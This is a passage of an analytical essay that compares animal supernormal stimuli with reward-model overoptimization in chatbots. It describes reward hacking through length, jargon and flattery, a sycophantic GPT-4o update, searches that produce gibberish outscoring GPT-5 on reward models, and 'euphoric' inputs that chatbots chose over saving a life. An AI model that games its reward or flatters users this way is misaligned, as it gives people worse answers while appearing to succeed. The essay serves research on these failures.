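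Both conclusions depend on treating a moral concept as if it were a single site in IT, on the grounds that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. Guo's data come from 21 sites and images viewed for a tenth of a second, so they can't show what happens when someone thinks for an hour about whether an action is right. Another commenter was willing to bet that a macaque given more than 100 milliseconds would identify the picture correctly. Experiments on people give some support to that guess.

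### Briefly fooled people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on three choices: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, then altered each photograph to fool all ten at once. The picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing.

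Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognize, so as a control the team also tested the same pattern upside down. Most people did worse with the pattern the right way up, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, though the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups, they chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more often than chance.

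The effect was much smaller in people than in machines. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers note in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. Two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to make the pictures got only 6% to 17% of them right, compared with 85% to 95% when the pattern was upside down.

The changes were also large. Guo and colleagues measured them at 48.7 on their own scale, nearly five times the size of the changes that produced their superstimuli. They add that above about 20, pasting part of the target object into the picture is enough to fool people. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their patterns disrupted some edges, strengthened others and altered textures. People saw the images for only 63 milliseconds and may reasonably have responded to slightly visible dog-like features.

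With unlimited time, people generally see the original animal. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain, which their networks lacked, may correct the first impression. But people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to other images that an attack on simple feed-forward networks would never produce.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported later experiments without the brief flash. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, described an experiment in which people saw two pictures, neither of a cat, and had to say which looked more like a cat. The team had altered one picture towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", so image quality alone could not explain a preference. Weak alterations biased people's choices by 2% to 3%, and stronger ones biased them more.

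That is good evidence that people's vision picks up some of the same patterns as a classifier, but it only weakly supports Sohl-Dickstein's fear of "manipulative superstimuli". A superstimulus would have to draw a stronger response than a real cat, and the experiment compared two pictures that weren't of cats.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a network gave an image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online volunteers. The first used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' formula images. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them did better than chance. People also beat chance on images that looked like television static, altered digits, and 3D objects with misleading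 textures. Zhou and Firestone did not test a change as small as the one made to the panda image, and doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in it.

In *eLife*, Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected to the 88% figure. It counted everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched on exactly one. If people guessed at random, about 26% would match on two or more and 37% on one, so the same method would count 45% of them as agreeing with the network. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched the network on even half of the images.

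Agreement also varied greatly between images. It was high for a "chain-link fence" that looked like one, and at or below chance for 21 of the 48. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues picked ten images and offered wrong answers that shared an obvious feature with each. One image was a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing and about 50% when the alternatives were random. For static-like images the team made to fool two ImageNet classifiers, agreement was no better than chance.

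The researchers chose those wrong answers to be tempting, so 28.5% isn't a typical rate of agreement. But the experiment explains the earlier result well. People notice that something is orange and curved, which is enough to rule out most random labels but not to single out "volcano", as the network does. A further test used images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label over 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were tempting.

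Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their volunteers had to choose a label, whereas a gull chick that pecks at a red rod is doing what it would do to its parent's bill. So even perfect agreement between the volunteers and the network would not have shown that the images were supernormal stimuli for people.

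The gap between neurons and behaviour may come partly from how the images were optimized. Guo and colleagues spent six days fitting their attack to one monkey's neurons, but the human studies used images optimized against machines. The shifts in people's choices are therefore a lower bound on what an attack could achieve. Guo and colleagues propose running the same daily cycle with a person's choices in place of spikes. If such an attack still changed people's answers by only a few per cent, that would be much stronger evidence that the brain corrects errors in individual neurons' responses.

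## Reward models: the score rises while quality falls

Neuroscientists evolve images that strongly activate a neuron so they can learn about the neuron. Chatbot developers run a similar search for answers that score highly on a reward model, but they want to keep those answers because users will read them.

### Two ways to raise the score

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The chatbot doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, a training program uses the scores to adjust the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many adjustments, the chatbot may give answers it would almost never have given before.

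Researchers measure how far either method has gone with the KL divergence, which compares the optimized chatbot's distribution of answers with the original's:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimized chatbot gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original gives it. KL is measured in nats. If every answer the optimized chatbot gives is 55 times as likely as it was for the original, the KL is about 4 nats.

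For best-of-n, researchers calculate the KL from n alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats this as an upper bound. The bound grows slowly with n, from about 6 nats when choosing from 1,000 answers to about 10 when choosing from 60,000.

### A large model in place of people

Researchers need a measure of quality separate from the score to detect a fall in quality. Asking people at every stage would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. They treated its score as the truth and called it the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. The chatbot is optimized to raise the score from one of these smaller models, which is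 called the proxy reward.

The team generated 100,000 pairs of answers, always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 chatbot against each proxy, using both methods, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards. They set the original chatbot's average reward to zero.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Optimization past the gold reward's peak is called overoptimization. For the plaster egg, the proxy would be the bird's urge to sit, and the gold reward would be the number of chicks that hatch.

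With $d$ for the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the later results up to n = 60,000.

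### Finding the peak

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues' tests covered up to 60,000 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
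| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the position of the peak, as the maximum reward.) Choosing from just 16 answers already achieves 90% of the maximum.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives

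$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$, or 7.4 nats. It returns to zero at $d \approx 7.4$, or 55 nats. The coefficients have different meanings in the two formulas. A $\beta$ of 0.25 in this formula would put the peak at about 400 nats. The formula gives an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small changes.

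In their experiments, both the rise and the later fall in gold reward took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

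The size of the chatbot mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%. The formula fitted very well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest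 proxy. The team did not test the formula with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall on their own. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above on gold, and answers that score 4 points above will average 2. The average gold reward keeps rising, half as fast as the proxy reward.

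Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers outside the proxy's training range. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better would learn to reward length, even past the point where extra length helps. By the same reasoning, a network would prefer a three-cell tail. This explanation is close to the strong version of the comparison with animals, but Gao and colleagues offered the example as an illustration and did not measure how the proxy reward changed with length. Their curves aren't generalization gradients either, because KL measures the total change in what the chatbot writes, whereas the butterfly experiment varied only the cylinder's flicker.

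Limited data doesn't have to cause a fall. Aouad and colleagues analysed an idealized case in which comparing some answers tells the proxy nothing about any others. They proved that the gain in gold reward can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ is the KL allowed, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Their ideal proxy gives each answer its expected quality, given the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared gets an average score, so an optimizer has no reason to prefer it. With such a proxy, the gold reward levels off instead of falling. The radial-basis networks that stop responding far from their stored examples have a similar advantage. For quality to fall, the proxy has to give high scores to answers it has little information about, or the comparisons themselves have to be misleading.

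In Wahi's even simpler example of a harmless error, a proxy scores every answer one point too high but still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing against it does no damage. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### What the KL penalty can do

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing the chatbot for moving away from the original. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

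$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The chatbot that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to give a good answer, which the proxy scores at 1, or a flawed one, which it scores at 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the flawed answer becomes 55 times as likely as the good one. With $\lambda$ at 1, it becomes 2.7 times as likely, and with $\lambda$ at 4, 1.3 times. A stronger penalty narrows the gap but never makes the good answer more likely, because it limits how far the chatbot follows the scores and doesn't correct them.

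Gao and colleagues' results fit this account. A stronger KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert states that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL, but cites no experiment for this.

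A small KL doesn't guarantee safety, because the original chatbot may already give some flawed answers that the proxy scores highly. A KL averaged per token (a word or piece of a word) can also be small even when whole answers have changed a lot. This probably happened in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where a model trained on legal questions went from 50% to 33% correct on 84 test questions while the logged KL was only about 0.007. If that figure were for whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points, apart from chance.

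### Longer answers and flattery

Gao and colleagues show which answers one of their smaller proxies scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, so the proxy scored a wrong answer much higher than the right one. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes. The gold model also scored this sentence higher than the sponge, at 0.55, so even the gold model was an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

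The most persistent known bias in reward models is towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it from the first language models trained on human feedback to current reward models. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues trained a small Qwen chatbot with reinforcement learning, and its answers became 43% longer. Its win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, but only from 15.5% to 21.9% after a correction for length. Length therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent gain, but the rest was probably real.

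The legal model's answers grew by an average of 86 words over the training run and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. These answers are a better parallel to a long tail or a fast flicker than the tornado is, because they exaggerate the look of legal writing. A closer test would increase one of these features in steps, such as the number of citations, and check whether the proxy reward kept rising once that feature exceeded anything in the training data.

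Reward models also favour flattery and agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the right answer the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested an answer, all five showed statistically significant sycophancy, though the four newer models showed much less than the old one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), researchers wrote prompts that contained a misconception and, for each prompt, sampled 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it. For a sizable share of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

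The effects can reach users. Lambert recalls that after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the chatbot praised a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

Sycophancy may be an error that reward models make even inside their training range. If judges prefer agreeable answers, a reward model that learns their choices accurately will score those answers higher. AI judges can have the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge followed written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to its choices still rewarded sycophancy. Gao and colleagues' design can't detect such errors because it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

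Huang and colleagues list markdown formatting and emojis among the other patterns that chatbots exploit. Some of these patterns may start out as real cues that the reward model then applies too widely. For example, if judges usually preferred a polite refusal to a harmful answer, an apology would often mark the better answer, and a reward model might learn to score apologies highly even in reply to harmless questions. This case would differ from that of the made-up network that preferred bright males, because nothing in that network's training linked brightness to the right species.

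### How far the pattern holds in current training

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

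Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a rating. In one experiment with such a model, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the chatbot's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate judge fell from 803 to 502. The researchers say they have not shown that people would find the later answers worse.

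Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned points for searching a lot, giving citations and following a format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar divergence between score and quality when the score comes from a checklist of criteria.

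These experiments show that the problem persists in 2026, but not how common it is, because researchers who study overoptimization tend to report the runs where it happens. Huang and colleagues' ordinary training runs still improved the chatbot, even after the correction for length.

### Errors that people can read

Most of the flawed answers in these experiments are fluent because the original chatbot is fluent. Best-of-n selects from that chatbot's answers, and reinforcement learning starts from the same chatbot, usually with a penalty for moving away from it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), odd punctuation and nonsense were rare in the Llama models' answers, but nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately".

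Training sometimes produces text that no person would write. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned points for critiques resembling human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques at great length, and its reward for reaching the right verdict declined. This resembles the fooling image of a remote control with too many buttons, because each critique might have deserved credit if it had appeared only once. Lambert also mentions chatbots that repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Those tokens need not exaggerate anything found in good answers, so they are closer to Arak and Enquist's hidden preferences.

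Such text rarely appears in ordinary training because a fluent chatbot seldom produces it, so its rarity is weak evidence that reward models would score it low. A search that edits the text directly is not limited to what a chatbot is likely to write.

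## Direct searches for what language-model scorers rate highest

A reward model scores an answer almost instantly, so researchers can test huge numbers of candidates, including every possible very short answer.

### Every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the public RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model, including words and parts of words in many languages, scraps of computer code, emoji and blank spaces. Because the models scored every token, the search method cannot have influenced which one came first.

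The table lists the top-scoring words for two reward models from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. It includes only the highest-scoring form of each word.

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
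| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Many people might choose the other words. The average token scored −5.3 with the first model and −6.8 with the second. "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above the first average, and "freedom" scored about six above the second.

A rough check of the published scores shows that capital letters, which look like a small exaggeration, don't consistently raise a word's score, so they are not a dimension like the butterfly's flicker. With the Llama-based model, "love", "Love" and "LOVE" scored 2.28, 2.67 and 3.25, but "freedom" scored higher than "Freedom". With the Gemma-based model, "WONDER" scored lower than "wonder".

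The two models differed most in what they scored lowest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues think the first pattern comes from training against harmful answers and the second from training for helpful ones. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect these words appear more often in rejected training answers than in preferred ones. If so, the models learned a real pattern in their data but applied it where it makes no sense.

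The team compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. The data included about 1.8 million choices covering more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question. Two reward models typically put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the website's visitors did so about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The paper reports these results as rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29. The visitors are volunteers and may not be typical of people in general, but this can't explain why the models disagree with each other.

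"Unconditional love" ranked first for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for one, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, for another. Neither of the last two answers obviously exaggerates anything. They look more like the hidden preferences of Arak and Enquist's networks.

### A liking for common words

Reward models also tend to overvalue common words. More frequent words scored significantly higher with eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question, with all ten when the question asked for the "best" thing, and with seven when it asked for the "worst" thing.

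Pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones, which could produce this result on its own. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". So on the positive questions, much of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for pleasant ones. The researchers compare the remaining preference to the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things they have encountered often. They suspect it comes from the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words before it was trained as a reward model.

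A preference for familiar answers works against supernormal responses. This preference is evidently weak, since the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" still ranked near the top.

### Bold capitals

There are too many longer answers to test them all. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers alone. Christian and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring longer answers by starting from a string such as a row of x's and repeatedly swapping tokens, using the gradient to predict which swaps would raise the score.

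With the Gemma-based model, the best short answers to the "greatest thing" question were "LIFE" and "LOVE" in capitals, surrounded by the asterisks that chatbots use to mark bold type. They scored 9.4 and 9.0, about twice as high as "LOVE" without asterisks. This is the study's closest parallel to the gull's red rod, because the search kept a good answer and added emphasis to it. However, bold type is common in chatbots' answers, so the asterisks may have raised the scores simply by making a lone word look more like a finished answer.

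The researchers then dropped the request for one word and asked for the best thing ever. One search produced a string that included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. Another started from a sensible statement that the answer is subjective and produced a string ending with "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". These strings are ungrammatical but recognizably warm and enthusiastic. Searches for the lowest score produced strings of code and symbols that scored around −16 or −17.

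Christian and colleagues call such strings linguistic "superstimuli" and present the searches as a proof of concept. The usual definition of a superstimulus requires comparing the string with a good ordinary answer to the same question.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their main target was a Llama-based reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the leaderboard. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the target's score, but scrambled its output before the target scored it, so the search could include unreadable text. The search needed only the target's scores, not access to its weights.

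They then tested the attack on 100 new prompts, with eight answers to each, and compared the results with GPT-5's answers and with random strings of tokens. They also attacked a second reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The table gives average scores.

| Answers | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, one form of scrambling | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish, another form | +43.78 | +14.81 |
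| GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |

All 800 answers behind the +43.78 figure scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. When one prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A string that repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with scraps of several languages, scored 43.75.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gibberish's average lead of 26.3 points over GPT-5 into a chance of about 1 in 260 billion that a judge would prefer the GPT-5 answer. The reward model's prediction is wrong, and no set of human choices could have justified that much certainty.

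GPT-5 didn't write its answers to score highly on this reward model, so other readable answers may score well above 17.48. A stricter test would compare the gibberish with the highest-scoring of several thousand fluent answers to each prompt.

### What the random strings rule out

Unfamiliarity alone lowered the score, so the successful gibberish did not score highly just because it lies far outside the training range. Random strings are just as meaningless, but none of them beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one.

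The high scores depend on particular patterns that the search found, so scrambling doesn't explain them either. Before training, the attacking model's scrambled answers averaged −18.15, lower than random tokens. Training raised the average to +43.78 while the scrambling stayed the same. Hein and colleagues' image classifiers likewise became more confident in noise than in real pictures only after a search.

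A few hundred random samples reveal almost nothing about the highest scores a reward model gives to strings of 2,048 tokens, because the number of possible strings has more than 10,000 digits. A developer who tested the model on random nonsense would see low scores and might conclude, without enough evidence, that it handles nonsense well.

The successful gibberish is full of repetition, and each copy might add to the score, as extra buttons did for the fooling image of a remote control. Zhang and colleagues tested this for the first form of scrambling by cutting the answers short and scoring them again. The average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, then rose from about 7 to more than 30 when the last 256 tokens were added. Most of the rise therefore came at the end, whereas the butterfly's response climbed steadily as the flicker got faster. The attack was trained on full-length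 answers, though, so it wasn't rewarded for making shorter ones score well.

### Text and images that chatbots prefer

For *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, searched for inputs that a chatbot itself would choose over others. They call the results "euphorics". The highest-scoring ones include some that anyone can read and others that look like noise.

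To measure preferences, the researchers gave chatbots many pairs of options. One question, which Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reproduces, was "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The team then fitted two numbers to each option: a utility $\mu$, for how strongly the chatbot tends to choose it, and a spread $\sigma$, for how much that varies. In the standard form of such a model, the chance of choosing A over B is

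$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If both spreads are 1 and A is two points ahead, the chatbot chooses A 92% of the time. The formula does the same job as Bradley–Terry, with a slightly different curve.

The researchers made text euphorics by using reinforcement learning to produce text that the chatbot would prefer. One for a Qwen model begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby". It then mentions fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, and ends with words such as "safe", "loved" and "enough". In contrived comparisons, chatbots chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

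Any of these details could appear in a description of a pleasant afternoon, but a real description would rarely contain so many of them and nothing else. The text therefore looks like an exaggeration of something the chatbot already prefers. Researchers could test this by adding the pleasant details one at a time and checking whether the utility keeps rising beyond that of any natural description.

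The images are 256 by 256 pixels, and people see only coloured noise in them. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, describes one search that started from noise with a utility of about −2, overtook the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. When the researchers ranked 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured.

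When asked what the images showed, the chatbots described kittens, baby pandas, hearts, smiley faces and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. If these descriptions reflect how the network processes the images, then the images, much like the text, combine many pleasant things, but people can't see those things in the images. The descriptions may instead be the chatbots' best guess at what a pleasant-seeming picture would contain.

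### What else the images changed

The search used only choices between pairs, but the images also raised other measures. According to the walk-through, the chatbots' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and the sentiment score of their open-ended answers rose by 0.48. The share of positive experiences in a set of test conversations rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall noticeably, so the images had not simply confused the chatbots.

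In another experiment, a chatbot chose repeatedly among four options without being told what each led to. One option led to euphoric images, two to natural images and one to images optimized to be disliked. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The Center for AI Safety takes the joint shift as evidence that the different measures reflect something in common. That is reasonable, but the common factor could be ordinary. If the network processes the noise as a picture of kittens, it will tend to choose the noise, report a higher rating and write more cheerfully, as it might after a real picture of kittens. The measures are also only moderately related to begin with; Williams notes an average correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and choices across 42 models.

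An image optimized for one chatbot had little or no effect on another, whereas other networks often misclassified Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits too. The lack of transfer suggests that the euphoric images depend on peculiarities of each network, although chatbots that read both text and images may differ from one another in more ways than digit classifiers do.

The researchers describe the chatbots as behaving as though they have wellbeing, but add that current systems are "not necessarily conscious". They also warn against research into inputs that minimize wellbeing unless the research community broadly supports it. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports the team's further caveat that developers may have trained chatbots to respond in these ways. In the same article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks whether the chatbot expresses feelings or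 plays the part of an assistant who would have them.

Williams argues that the experiments can't distinguish pleasure from a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, or role-play. The comparison with animals holds in any of these cases, because it requires only that an optimized input draw a stronger response than natural ones, as the euphoric images do. An ethologist can similarly count a chick's pecks without knowing what the chick feels.

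A model's strong preference for something is not evidence that it is good for people. The ML Safety Newsletter's *AI Wellbeing* reports that some models preferred large-scale nuclear war to being shown one of the inputs optimized to be disliked, and cautions that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

### Why some searches end in readable text

Reinforcement learning produced both the gibberish and the warm-sunlight text, so the type of algorithm can't explain why people can read only one of them. The difference more likely depends on what each search could easily produce. A search that trains a fluent language model will usually find fluent answers first, but Zhang and colleagues' scrambling prevented this. The image search adjusted pixels directly, so it had no tendency towards natural pictures. In Wang and Ponce's experiments on monkeys, much of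 what a search produced was also due to the image generator.

A search that can put any token anywhere doesn't always produce gibberish. Christian and colleagues' search had that freedom and still produced "LOVE" in bold capitals and cheerful nonsense about friends and bliss. Length may be part of the reason, since their strings were at most a few dozen tokens long, whereas Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored well only at around 2,000 tokens. The reward models also differ. In one study, the Gemma-based model gave strings of code the lowest scores, while in the other, programming terms filled some of the highest-scoring answers.

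To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both searches on the same reward model, with the same prompts and length limit. The scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable because each reward model has its own scale.

Ordinary training may also miss high-scoring gibberish because it changes a chatbot in small steps, starting from fluent text, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Random strings score badly, and so do shortened versions of the successful gibberish. If most text between a good answer and the best gibberish also scores badly, each small step towards gibberish would lower the reward, and training would tend to stay with readable flaws such as length and flattery. An attacker who can submit any text to the reward model can try gibberish directly, without going through the low-scoring text in between.

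## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Gull chicks, classifiers and reward models all respond too strongly to some inputs, but both the inputs and the searches that found them are very different in each case.

| Case | What is exaggerated | Can people name it? | Distance from training range | Who searched, and with what feedback | Does it transfer? | What the error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
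| Red rod, gull chicks | Redness, thinness and contrast together | Yes, but not which one matters | Outside it in several features | Ethologists, counting pecks | Across chicks | A few wasted pecks |
| Fast flicker, fritillaries | Flicker rate | Yes | Well beyond any female's | An ethologist, watching males | Across males | A wasted chase |
| Shifted colour, pigeons | Difference from the unrewarded colour | Yes | About 10 nm | A psychologist, counting pecks | Across birds | Unpaid pecks |
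| Blue cloth, biting flies | Probably blue relative to green | Yes | Probably bluer than any hide | People who make traps, counting flies | Across species | Often death |
| Altered photographs, classifiers | Faint patterns, some of them real signs of the wrong category | No | Tiny in each pixel | A program, following the gradient | Often to other networks, barely to people | A wrong label |
| Fooling images, classifiers | Repeated parts, or nothing obvious | Sometimes | Far | A program, using the network's confidence | Partly | A wrong label |
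| Altered photographs, monkey neurons | Faint patterns | No | Small in each pixel | A program, using a model refitted to spikes | Unknown | None known |
| Long or flattering answers, reward models | Length, agreement, jargon | Yes | From inside it to somewhat outside | Chatbot training, using the proxy reward | Across many reward models | Worse answers for users |
| Gibberish, reward models | Nothing obvious | No | Far | A program, using only the score | Unknown | A useless answer with a top score |
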